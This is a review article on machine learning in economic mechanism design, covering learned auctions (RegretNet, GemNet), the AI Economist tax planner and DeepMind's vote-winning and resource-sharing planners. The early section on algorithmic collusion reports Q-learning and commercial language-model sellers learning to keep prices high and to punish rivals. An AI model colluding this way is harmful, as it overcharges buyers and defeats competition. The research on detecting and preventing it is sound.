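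Under the second-price rule, a winning bidder pays the same whether it outbids its rival by 0.05 or 0.50. It has no reason to stay just above its rival, so the two tend to meet again at higher bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by making the programs try low bids more often, and bids then fell below the equilibrium under the second-price rule too. The programs still bid competitively when the winner paid mostly the second-highest bid and a little of their own, even though no strategy was dominant under that rule. The dominant strategy in second-price auctions therefore does not fully explain the difference.

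As a remedy, they told both bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what every bid would have earned and revise all its estimates at once. When the rival bids 0.35, the program calculates that 0.30 would have earned nothing and stops going back to it. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google started telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won when it moved to first-price auctions.

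The remedy works only if bidders' programs use the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that remember recent bids might use the information to take turns winning, as companies in the FCC's auctions used published bids to signal to each other. Other measures helped less. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they came back when the programs gave more weight to the future. A reserve price of 0.20 did little more than rule out bids below it.

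It is unclear how common the problem is outside such simulations. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the low revenue appears when identical bidders use specific versions of Q-learning.

### Which learners collude?

Programs that set prices can collude too. In an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found similar behaviour in commercial language models.

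Nisan and Zerah (2026) show in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that prices in this pricing game end up close to the competitive level if both sellers learn to stop using any price that has done worse than some other price in nearly every past round. Multiplicative weights has this property, and so does any algorithm with low swap regret, which measures how much a participant would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. The weaker requirement of low regret is not enough, because some no-regret learners reach arbitrarily high prices when buyers cannot buy elsewhere.

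Calvano's sellers lacked the property because they looked ahead. They remembered the last prices and could learn that undercutting a rival today lowers later profits, so they passed up the immediate gain. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limit of their result, since sufficiently clever sellers will also look ahead. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had no such memory and came to bid low because their estimates were outdated. A designer therefore has to guard against both foresight and outdated estimates.

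Less is known in theory about learners in first-price auctions. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a proof that one class of no-regret bidders reaches the same outcome as in a second-price auction if their bidding settles down, but the proof doesn't establish that it will. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen, 2026) gives the first polynomial bounds on how quickly revenue recovers when bidders have low swap regret.

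A seller can also exploit bidders who use some of the standard learning algorithms if it knows how they learn, for example by changing the rules between rounds. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for learning algorithms that withstand this exploitation.

Several studies suggest that collusion depends on details a designer might be able to change. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that simulated power companies learned to keep prices above the competitive level, particularly when the network limited how much electricity could reach buyers from elsewhere. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical language-model sellers that gave weight to future profits took an average of 195 rounds to settle into high prices. The study also paired sellers that differed in patience, data or algorithm.

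The timing of price changes also matters. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) let two simple Q-learning sellers change their prices simultaneously for 100,000 updates, then made them take turns. The sellers ended up charging low prices most of the time. Sellers have to raise their prices together to escape a price war, because a seller who does so alone loses customers. Some sellers sustain high prices by threatening to punish each other. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a method, CURB, that targets these threats. Switching to a second-price rule helps only in auctions, and audits detect collusion only after it has happened.

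## How can a rule be found by training when participants are assumed to maximise their payoff?

Learning can help designers as well as participants. The best-known examples are RegretNet, which learns auction rules, and the AI Economist, which learns tax rules. In both, the researchers assume payoff-maximising participants rather than fitting a model to human behaviour.

### Where the proofs run out

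Myerson worked out the best auction for a single item. The problem is much harder with two items, even with only one buyer. Suppose the buyer's value for each item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller has no use for the items.

| What the seller offers | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Each item separately at 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the pair, at 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Either item at 0.67, or the pair at 0.86 | 0.55 |

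Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent showed in 2006 that the last offer is the best possible. Selling the two items together helps because few buyers place a low value on both.

With one item, a seller can rank buyers from the lowest value to the highest, and mainly has to stop each from claiming a slightly lower value. With two items, a buyer with values of 0.9 and 0.3 ranks neither above nor below one with values of 0.3 and 0.9, so the seller doesn't know in advance which lies will matter. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* that, as a result, the best rule for a single buyer may involve selling lottery tickets for the items, sometimes infinitely many kinds, and the seller's best possible revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise.

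For several bidders and several items, theorists know the best strategy-proof auction only in very special cases. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues solved the case in which each bidder's value for each item is independently either one fixed low number or one fixed high number, for any number of bidders and items. In their auction, each item that somebody values highly goes to one of the bidders who value it highly. The remaining items go together to the bidder with the most items that nobody else values highly, or stay unsold. They also proved that if the number of possible values can grow, finding the exact optimum is #P-hard, even with one bidder or two items, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

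In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer search for the rule, which they called automated mechanism design. Their program listed every combination of values that bidders might have and chose an outcome and payments for each, on the condition that nobody could gain by lying about their values. The list quickly becomes too long. Two bidders, three items and five possible values per item give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations and about 4 million conditions, and solving a problem of this size took 69 hours in one test. Five bidders and ten items would give more than 10³⁴ combinations.

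### How RegretNet works

RegretNet replaces the list with neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) used two networks that each receive all the bids.

The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item, and the probability that the item stays unsold. For each item, these probabilities add up to 1, so the auction never sells an item twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of what their allocation is worth according to their bids. Because the fraction is never above 1, an honest bidder never expects to lose money. Suppose someone bids 0.8 and 0.6 for two items, and gets the first for certain and the second half the time. This allocation is worth 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, so with a fraction of 0.7 they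 pay 0.77.

Nothing in this design makes honesty the best strategy. To measure how far the auction is from being strategy-proof, Dütting and colleagues calculated each bidder's regret, the most they could gain by lying while the others are honest:

$$\text{rgt}_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{b}\,u_i(b,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i})\Big]$$

Here *v*ᵢ is bidder *i*'s true values, *v*₋ᵢ is everyone else's, *b* is any report bidder *i* could make, and *u*ᵢ is the resulting payoff. The average is over all the bidders' possible values. This regret differs from that of a no-regret learner, which compares actions over past rounds. In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 gains nothing by bidding 10 but almost 3 by bidding just over 7, so their regret is about 3, whereas in a second-price auction it is zero.

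Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 random sets of bidders' values from the distribution that the designer assumes.
2. For each bidder in each set, look for the most profitable lie by adjusting a false report 25 times, each time in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff.
3. Calculate the revenue if everyone is honest, and the average gain from the lies found in step 2.
4. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce the quantity

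$$-\text{revenue}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\text{rgt}_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i\text{rgt}_i\Big)^2$$

5. Once every hundred batches, raise each penalty λᵢ in proportion to that bidder's remaining regret.

The number ρ also rises during training. At first the penalties are small and the networks mostly learn to raise revenue. As the penalties grow, the networks have to remove the opportunities for lying. Step 3 calculates revenue from honest bids because payoff-maximising bidders have no reason to lie once regret has disappeared. The rational model is therefore used only in the search for profitable lies.

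For the single buyer with two items, RegretNet's revenue was 0.554, compared with 0.550 for the known optimum, and its average regret was below 0.001. It also allocated the items in almost the same way as the optimal auction. No strategy-proof auction can earn more than the optimum, so RegretNet earned the extra 0.004 because it was not quite strategy-proof.

With two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best earlier strategy-proof design. Dütting and colleagues thought RegretNet's small regret was very unlikely to explain the whole difference. RegretNet also took about 9 hours on the problem that took the older method 69 hours.

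### Why a small regret is weaker than a proof

Average regret can be low even when a few bidders can gain far more than the rest by lying. If one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.1 and the others nothing, average regret is only 0.001. Measured regret can also be too low, because the search may miss the best lie. Curry, Fan and colleagues add in *Automated Mechanism Design* that a bidder may change their bid a great deal for a tiny gain. The revenue figure assumes honest bids, so it may be wrong by much more than the regret suggests.

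Removing the last bit of regret can also be expensive. According to ICLR Blog Track's *Auction Learning as a Two Player Game*, there is a way to turn a single-buyer auction with revenue *P* and regret *R* into a strategy-proof one with revenue

$$(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R})^2$$

For a revenue of 0.554 and a regret of 0.001, this gives 0.508. The seller would earn more by offering the pair at 0.82.

ALGNet, a successor to RegretNet, bases its training objective on this formula and uses a second neural network to generate false bids. This makes training less sensitive to the choice of settings. RegretNet needed different penalty settings for different auctions, and with the wrong settings its auctions could earn less from five bidders than from three. ALGNet is still only approximately strategy-proof.

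One reason to tolerate some regret is that requiring strategy-proofness can reduce the total value a rule can guarantee when computing time is limited. Novikov cites a result for auctions in which an item adds less value the more items a bidder already has. With *m* items, if bidders can be asked only a manageable number of questions, a strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee more than roughly 1/√*m* of the highest possible total value. Without the strategy-proofness requirement, a rule can guarantee a share that doesn't shrink as items are added.

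### Rules that are strategy-proof by construction

With a single buyer, a designer can avoid regret by training a menu. In RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, training adjusts the bundles on the menu and their prices. The buyer gets whichever offer is best according to their report, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy, as under Burkov's fair play principle.

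With several bidders, each bidder's menu has to depend on the others' bids, and two bidders may choose the same item. One solution is to train an affine maximizer, a version of VCG that gives some bidders more weight and some outcomes a bonus. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) does this for auctions that may include lotteries. The trained auction is always strategy-proof, but the best auction may not be an affine maximizer.

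*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) instead trains a separate menu for each bidder. Suppose bidder A's favourite offer is the first item and bidder B's is both items, so their choices clash. The auction cannot just take the first item away from B, because B's bids help set A's menu and B could then gain by lying to change what A chooses. GemNet discourages such clashes during training, then raises prices to remove any that remain. Here it could raise B's price for the pair until B prefers the second item alone. It checks a grid of possible values and adds a safety margin to cover the values in between.

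In tests with up to eight bidders and ten items, GemNet always earned more revenue than the affine maximizers. It earned slightly less than RegretNet, but some of RegretNet's reported revenue depends on bidders being truthful even when they would profit from lying.

GemNet's designers could not tell how close its auctions were to the best possible. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) trained a network to find an upper limit on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction. For uniformly distributed values, the limit is valid even if training goes badly, and better training only lowers it. With two items, the limit was within 1.8 per cent of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and 3.7 per cent for three, so GemNet's auctions are close to optimal in these cases.

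Jiang and colleagues also showed that RegretNet can overstate how much a strategy-proof auction could earn. In one solved case with two bidders, two items and values of either 3 or 4, such an auction can earn at most 7.477. GemNet reached this maximum, while RegretNet gave a figure of 7.502.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) returns to a single item but drops Myerson's assumption that bidders' values are independent. If values are correlated, selling to the bidder expected to bring in the most revenue can mean that a winner would lose by bidding higher, in which case the auction is not strategy-proof. Finding even an approximately optimal strategy-proof rule is NP-hard.

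Guo and colleagues train a very small network to imitate the revenue-seeking rule, then use an exact solver to check that a winner who raises their bid always still wins. If the check fails, they retrain the network on the counterexamples or repair the rule directly. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, which makes the auction strategy-proof. In their main comparison, its revenue was on average 0.26 per cent below an upper limit that may be out of reach for any strategy-proof auction. A version of RegretNet made strategy-proof by the same method fell 2.7 per cent below that limit. The exact check limits them to small networks.

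In March 2025 Curry and colleagues knew of no important real auction designed by such general methods. Most of the research assumes that designers can obtain hundreds of thousands of samples of bidders' values. RegretNet's training used 640,000 samples, which are easy to obtain in a simulation but not for a government selling a few licences.

### Training the taxpayers along with the tax

An auction designer can avoid predicting bids by making honest bidding the best strategy, but a government setting an income tax has to predict how much people will work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) therefore trained simulated workers and a planner together.

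Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. A worker's utility rises with coins, by less for each additional coin, and falls with effort. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in increments of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner observes incomes and trades but not skills. At the end of the year, the workers share the tax revenue equally.

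Training has two levels. Each worker learns by trial and error to maximise its utility under the taxes it faces. The planner learns to set tax rates that improve the group's result, measured either as equality multiplied by total income or as average utility weighted towards people with low incomes.

The main comparison was with a formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001. At income *z*, the best tax rate on an extra coin is

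$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

*G* is the weight that the government gives to people earning more than *z*, relative to the average person. A lower *G* leads to a higher tax. A higher rate at *z* discourages people who earn about *z* and collects money from everyone who earns more. α measures the relative size of these two groups. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent.

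Saez assumed that everyone makes a single decision about how much to work. When Zheng and colleagues simulated such an economy, the planner learned almost exactly the rates given by the formula. In the ten-year economy with trade, it did better. These are its gains over the formula in the main layout:

| Planner's objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × total income | More than 12% | 8.6% |
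| Weighted average utility | More than 8% | 2% |

The planner also did better than a version of the 2018 US federal tax schedule and better than no tax, which gave the highest production and the lowest equality. Its advantage was statistically significant in every comparison across six layouts except one with the US schedule.

The Saez formula did worse because it ignores how workers affect each other. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income although none of them earned enough to pay that rate. A standard estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If *G* is 0.4 and α is 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 26 per cent with the lower elasticity and 9 per cent with the higher one. Zheng and colleagues used the best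 value in their comparison, so the planner's advantage did not come from a poor estimate.

### Tax gaming

In the four-worker economy, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on either side. High earners responded by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 50 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. Someone who earns 150 every year pays 118 over two years, while someone who earns nothing one year and 300 the next pays only 78. Varying income this way does not save tax when rates rise steadily with income, and the workers did not do it under the US schedule. It reduced the planner's revenue under the learned schedule, but that schedule still collected the most overall.

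No one programmed the workers to avoid taxes this way, so training can reveal loopholes before a government adopts a rule. But it reveals only loopholes that exist in the simulation, where workers could not hide income or move abroad.

### Why two-level training is unstable

Changing the taxes alters what the workers should do, and their behaviour in turn alters which taxes are best. Training is most difficult in the early stages, when a worker that has not yet learned to earn much may face high random taxes and find that effort only lowers its utility. It may then stop working, which leaves the planner with nothing useful to learn from.

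Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers with no taxes and no penalty for effort, then introduced the penalty and finally the taxes. They also kept the planner's choices highly random for a while, so that the workers learned to respond to many tax schedules. The planner began to optimise the rates after about 30 million steps. If it started too soon, it failed to improve. Results still swung widely early in training, but repeated runs in the same economy ended with similar schedules, which suggests that the final result was not due to chance.

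Another solution is to keep the rule fixed while the participants learn. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which four players with unequal budgets contribute to a fund, the fund grows by 60 per cent, and a planner divides it among them. Simulated players took ten learning steps under a fixed rule. The planner then adjusted the rule to raise their total earnings over all ten steps, and new, untrained players started under the revised rule. This planner considered the whole learning period, whereas the one in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* looked only one learning step ahead. The drawback is that every adjustment requires the players to learn from scratch.

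The trained rule did better than four standard rules, including one that divides the fund in proportion to contributions. Under proportional division, each coin contributed returns 1.6 coins, so rational players should eventually contribute everything, which gives the highest total earnings possible under any rule. The trained rule's advantage with simulated players must therefore have come from getting them to contribute sooner.

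### From simulated maximisers to people

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the first version of that work, tested a learned tax schedule on people. Groups of four Americans, recruited online, played five-minute games for a bonus of up to 10 dollars. The researchers used one fixed schedule from the simulations without retraining it, but divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

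In the first batch, with 58 people, the learned schedule was about as good as the Saez schedule on equality multiplied by total income, and significantly better than no tax. In the second batch, it was significantly better than all the alternatives on average utility weighted towards people with low incomes. In simulation, that early version of the learned schedule had beaten the Saez formula by 16 per cent on equality multiplied by total income.

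The researchers left trade out of the experiment because they found no trading interface that people could use easily, so the experiment couldn't test whether the learned schedule handles trade between real people better than the Saez formula does. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build, which helped them behave like the maximisers in the simulation. Some players still blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins. They suspected technical problems or players who weren't taking part properly, but income was also one of the results they were comparing.

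Balaguer and colleagues tested their rule on 236 groups of people, and it again did better than the standard rules. They discarded 39 per cent of the responses because random moves had replaced those of players who dropped out, but the remaining players in those groups had been responding to partly random partners.

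## What changes when the behavioural model is learned from people?

The AI Economist and the planner in Balaguer and colleagues' *The Good Shepherd* both learned their rules by training on simulated players who maximise their own payoff. Both sets of rules worked reasonably well on people, but neither experiment compared them with those of a planner trained on more lifelike players. Researchers at DeepMind made that comparison in 2022.

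### Training against imitations of people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, worked in five steps:

1. Groups of people play a game for money under a variety of rules, and the researchers record every choice.
2. A neural network learns to predict each person's next choice from what that person could see at the time.
3. The planner sets the rule in simulated games between copies of this network, and training adjusts the planner to raise its score.
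4. New people play under the finished rule and under rival rules.
5. The researchers add the new games to the old ones and return to step 2.

The researchers needed the copies, which they call virtual players, because training uses far more games than people could play. They had records of about 4,800 ten-round games, some incomplete, while the planner trained on about 10 million simulated ones.

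A virtual player receives the four players' endowments, latest contributions and latest payouts, and can retain information from earlier rounds. It outputs a probability for each contribution the player could make next. It has no built-in description of what people want. In the first round, for example, most of the richest players contributed none, half or all of their coins. A good virtual player should reproduce this pattern, although no calculation of payoffs would favour half in particular.

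### The investment game

The game is much the same as the one in *The Good Shepherd*, with four players and a fund that grows by 60 per cent. In each of ten rounds, every player receives an endowment of coins. One player always gets 10 coins, and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players privately choose how many coins to contribute, and a referee divides the whole fund among them. A player with endowment *e* who contributes *c* and receives *y* ends the round with *e* − *c* + *y*.

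The referee can be the planner or a fixed rule. Koster and colleagues used three fixed rules, named after political philosophies. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, which the rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Shares depend on | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
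| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, all are equal | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, players get back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, which makes the game a social dilemma. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Under the libertarian rule, which is proportional division, the dilemma disappears, and contributions rose. But if everyone contributes everything, the richest player ends up with two and a half times as much as each of the others.

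Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat. If everybody contributes everything, each player receives 8.8 coins, so the richest player would do better to keep all 10. If the richest player does that and the others still contribute everything, the others receive only 6.4 each.

### Winning votes

The planner's objective was to win votes against a rival rule. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much they had received from the fund relative to their endowment, so the virtual players voted on that basis. If a virtual player with an endowment of 4 coins a round received 4 more coins in total under one rule than under another, it had about an 80 per cent chance of voting for the first.

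Training produced a rule that resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to plot.

In the test, each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted between the two. A lottery picked the rule for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being picked equalled its share of the votes, so nobody had a reason to vote against their own preference.

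| Rival rule | Votes for the planner |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,768 (54%) |

The published paper gives the last total as 1,744, but the counts by endowment in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), add up to 1,768.

The planner won 65 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were equal, but only 44 per cent when the poorer players had 2 coins each. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted between 51 and 52 per cent for every set of endowments. These predictions were correct that the planner would win narrowly overall, but understated how much people's preferences depended on inequality.

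The planner also beat the libertarian rule when endowments were equal, with 60 per cent of the vote, although players already earn the most under that rule by contributing everything. Players had to learn how each rule worked by experience. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the planner overpaid generous contributors, so players learned more quickly to contribute.

Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the planner won 62 per cent of the vote against them. The human referees were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. The players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues think some might have preferred the human if they had known.

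### Imitated players against rational ones

These votes show that the planner's rule was popular, but not that the planner had to be trained with virtual players that imitate people. Koster and colleagues therefore trained a second planner in the same way, but with players that maximise their payoffs.

Each rational player contributes a share of its endowment that depends on a number *g*, its generosity. After every round, it changes *g* in the direction that would have raised its own return:

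$$c_i=\frac{e_i}{1+\exp(-g_i)},\qquad g_i\leftarrow g_i+\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\big(e_i-c_i+y_i\big)$$

The learning speed α and the starting generosity vary randomly between players. A rational player calculates exactly how its payout would change if it contributed more or less, assuming that the others' contributions stay the same and considering only the current round. It votes by the same formula as the virtual players, which came from human data. The two planners differed only in how their simulated players decided what to contribute.

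In a new experiment, 736 people played under both planners, and 421 of them (57.2 per cent) voted for the one trained on imitations.

When endowments were unequal, the rational planner paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and neglected the richest. This could win three votes out of four if the richest player kept contributing, but could leave the poorer players with less than an equal split if the richest stopped. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the fund grows to 35.2 coins if everyone contributes everything. That is enough to give each poorer player 11.7 if the richest gets nothing, or 8.8 if all four share equally. But if the richest player gets nothing back and stops contributing, the fund grows to only 19.2 coins, and the poorer players get 6.4 each.

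In the experiment, the richest players quickly stopped contributing. Groups earned less in total under the rational planner, and even the poorer players lost out. The planner had learned this policy by maximising simulated votes, so the rational players in the simulation had presumably kept contributing for longer than people do.

The preprint breaks the votes down by endowment:

| Endowments | Votes for the planner trained on imitations |
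|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 48% |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the two groups with moderate inequality. Each row is based on about 150 votes, so the other three results are too close to an even split to show a preference. Koster and colleagues conclude that the rational model may describe people well when everyone starts with the same amount. That makes sense, because those groups have no rich player for a planner to exploit. But their account of the neglected rich player applies to all the unequal groups, so it doesn't explain why the vote was so close in the two most unequal groups.

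The result also depends on how the researchers built the rational players. They chose the learning speeds partly so that the players' behaviour would stabilise within ten rounds. A planner trained on players who withdraw faster, or who look further ahead, might have learned not to neglect the richest player.

The planner's objective may matter just as much. The rule in *The Good Shepherd* carried over to groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10 : 5 : 4 : 3. But that planner's score was the players' total earnings, so it gained nothing by taking from one player to please the other three. A planner that needs three votes out of four gains from doing this, and it has to predict much more precisely how much the richest player will tolerate. Human data are probably most valuable when the designer's objective rewards pushing some participants close to the point where they withdraw.

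### Starting from a random rule

Democratic AI started with an advantage because its planner trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, tried to train a planner without that advantage. Their first groups played two investment games under the same random rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only because people's choices varied, but the votes still showed what players liked. The researchers built models that imitated these players, trained a planner to win votes against copies of itself, and recruited new groups to play under the improved rule. They ran this cycle seven times, with 1,656 people, at a cost of about $40,000.

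The cycle had to be repeated because people play differently when the rule changes, and the early imitations predicted later groups less and less accurately. The planner also became stricter with each cycle. For example, when the poorer players contributed 2 of their 8 coins and the richest contributed nothing, the richest player's share of the fund fell from 17 per cent after the fourth cycle to 6 per cent after the seventh.

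The final rule was similar to Democratic AI's, although it required about a quarter as many recorded games. It won 54.3 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tacchetti and colleagues later described it as more popular than strong rules designed by people, but this result does not support so strong a claim.

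The method also requires testing random and partly trained rules on people. That is harmless in a game played for a few dollars, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method is suitable only where collecting data this way is safe.

### A common pool that can run out

In the investment game, players get the same endowments however selfishly they behaved in the previous round. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, studied a game in which selfishness leaves less to share later. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round *t*, the planner allocates *e* units to each player, who returns some amount *c* and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, so the pool changes as follows:

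$$R_{t+1}=\min\Big(200,\;R_t-\sum_i e_{i,t}+1.4\sum_i c_{i,t}\Big)$$

If the pool runs out, it cannot recover. The planner's score is the total that the players keep over 40 rounds.

The group can keep about 29 per cent of what it receives without shrinking the pool, because the remaining 71 per cent grows back to the original amount. If the planner divides all 200 units equally, each player can keep about 14 of their 50 units each round. A player who keeps all 50 gains another 36 in that round but shrinks the next pool by 50 units.

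Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three fixed rules, all given by one formula:

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With *w* = 1, everyone gets an equal share, so players can return nothing and still receive as much as the others. With *w* = 0, each player's allocation is proportional to what they returned in the previous round. A player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is permanently excluded from the game. The mixed rule sets *w* to 0.5.

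The researchers trained virtual players on 537 earlier games, trained the planner against those players, and then recruited 160 new groups, 40 for each rule. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in what players kept. It is 0 if everyone kept the same amount and rises towards 1 as one player's share grows.

| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
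|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150 per cent more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the most productive of the other three. Inequality was lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because nobody received much. On average, more players stayed active under the planner than under the equal or proportional rule, but not significantly more than under the mixed rule.

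The planner often stopped allocating units to players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, apparently to draw them back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled. In simulations, false readings of the pool level changed its allocations in the same way, so the reading itself was affecting its allocations.

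The study did not include a planner trained on rational players, so it shows that training on imitations of people can produce a successful planner, but not that these imitations are necessary.

### A simple rule that worked as well

Koster and colleagues then looked for a rule that people could understand. They kept the formula for the fixed rules but let *w* depend on the pool:

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

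The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it gave the highest total in simulations with virtual players. When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share, including players who had dropped out. At 190 units, about a third of the allocation is equal and the rest is proportional. The equal part falls to a tenth at 180 units and to almost nothing at 150. Excluded players therefore return only when the pool is large enough to give them a useful amount.

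In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, groups produced more under this simple rule and under the planner than under the proportional rule. Totals under the simple rule and the planner did not differ significantly, but the simple rule led to the least inequality of the three. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted its success, although the players' training data included no games played under it. The researchers then retrained the planner on 990 games. In a third experiment, groups produced somewhat more under the retrained planner than under the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

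Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. But the groups that played under it had read a clear explanation of how it worked before the game, while the researchers deliberately told the planner's groups only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings therefore don't show how much of the preference came from the rule and how much from the explanation. A rule that is easy to explain still helps a designer who needs public support.

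A fourth experiment tested whether the planner succeeded only because people were new to it. Eighty groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for the proportional rule explained the 29 per cent limit.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the approach to networks in which each player shares several small pools with neighbours. Its planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent under proportional allocation and almost none under equal allocation. The paper also turned the planner's policy into simpler rules, one of which protects players with few connections from falling into poverty and limits how much well-connected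 players accumulate. But the players in the study followed a formula from evolutionary game theory, and no people have yet played under these rules.

### The case for deep mechanism design

Tacchetti and colleagues call this research deep mechanism design. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and several had taken part in the studies they review. They argue for the approach partly because proofs and the rational model have limits. They add that traditional simulations test only the kinds of rules a researcher has thought of, while a neural network can search a far wider range.

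Learning the behavioural model from people creates a circular problem. A designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but can only observe how people behave under that rule once it exists. HCMD-zero deals with this by alternating between modelling people and finding a better rule. A model that imitates people can also miss sudden changes in a whole group. For example, a model trained on the years when few people owned a telephone would not predict how quickly others bought one once enough of their friends had.

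Participants may also try to manipulate the rule, since training it on imitations of people does not make it strategy-proof. People who know the designer is recording their behaviour might even act differently to influence the training. For instance, a rich player in the investment game could stop contributing as soon as redistribution starts, so that the next planner learns to leave rich players alone.

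The choice of objective also raises ethical questions, because maximising votes can sacrifice a minority and the designer has to decide whose votes to collect. A government may struggle to justify a policy that nobody can explain. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at a "proof-of-concept stage" and note that researchers do not consider such rules ready for real use.

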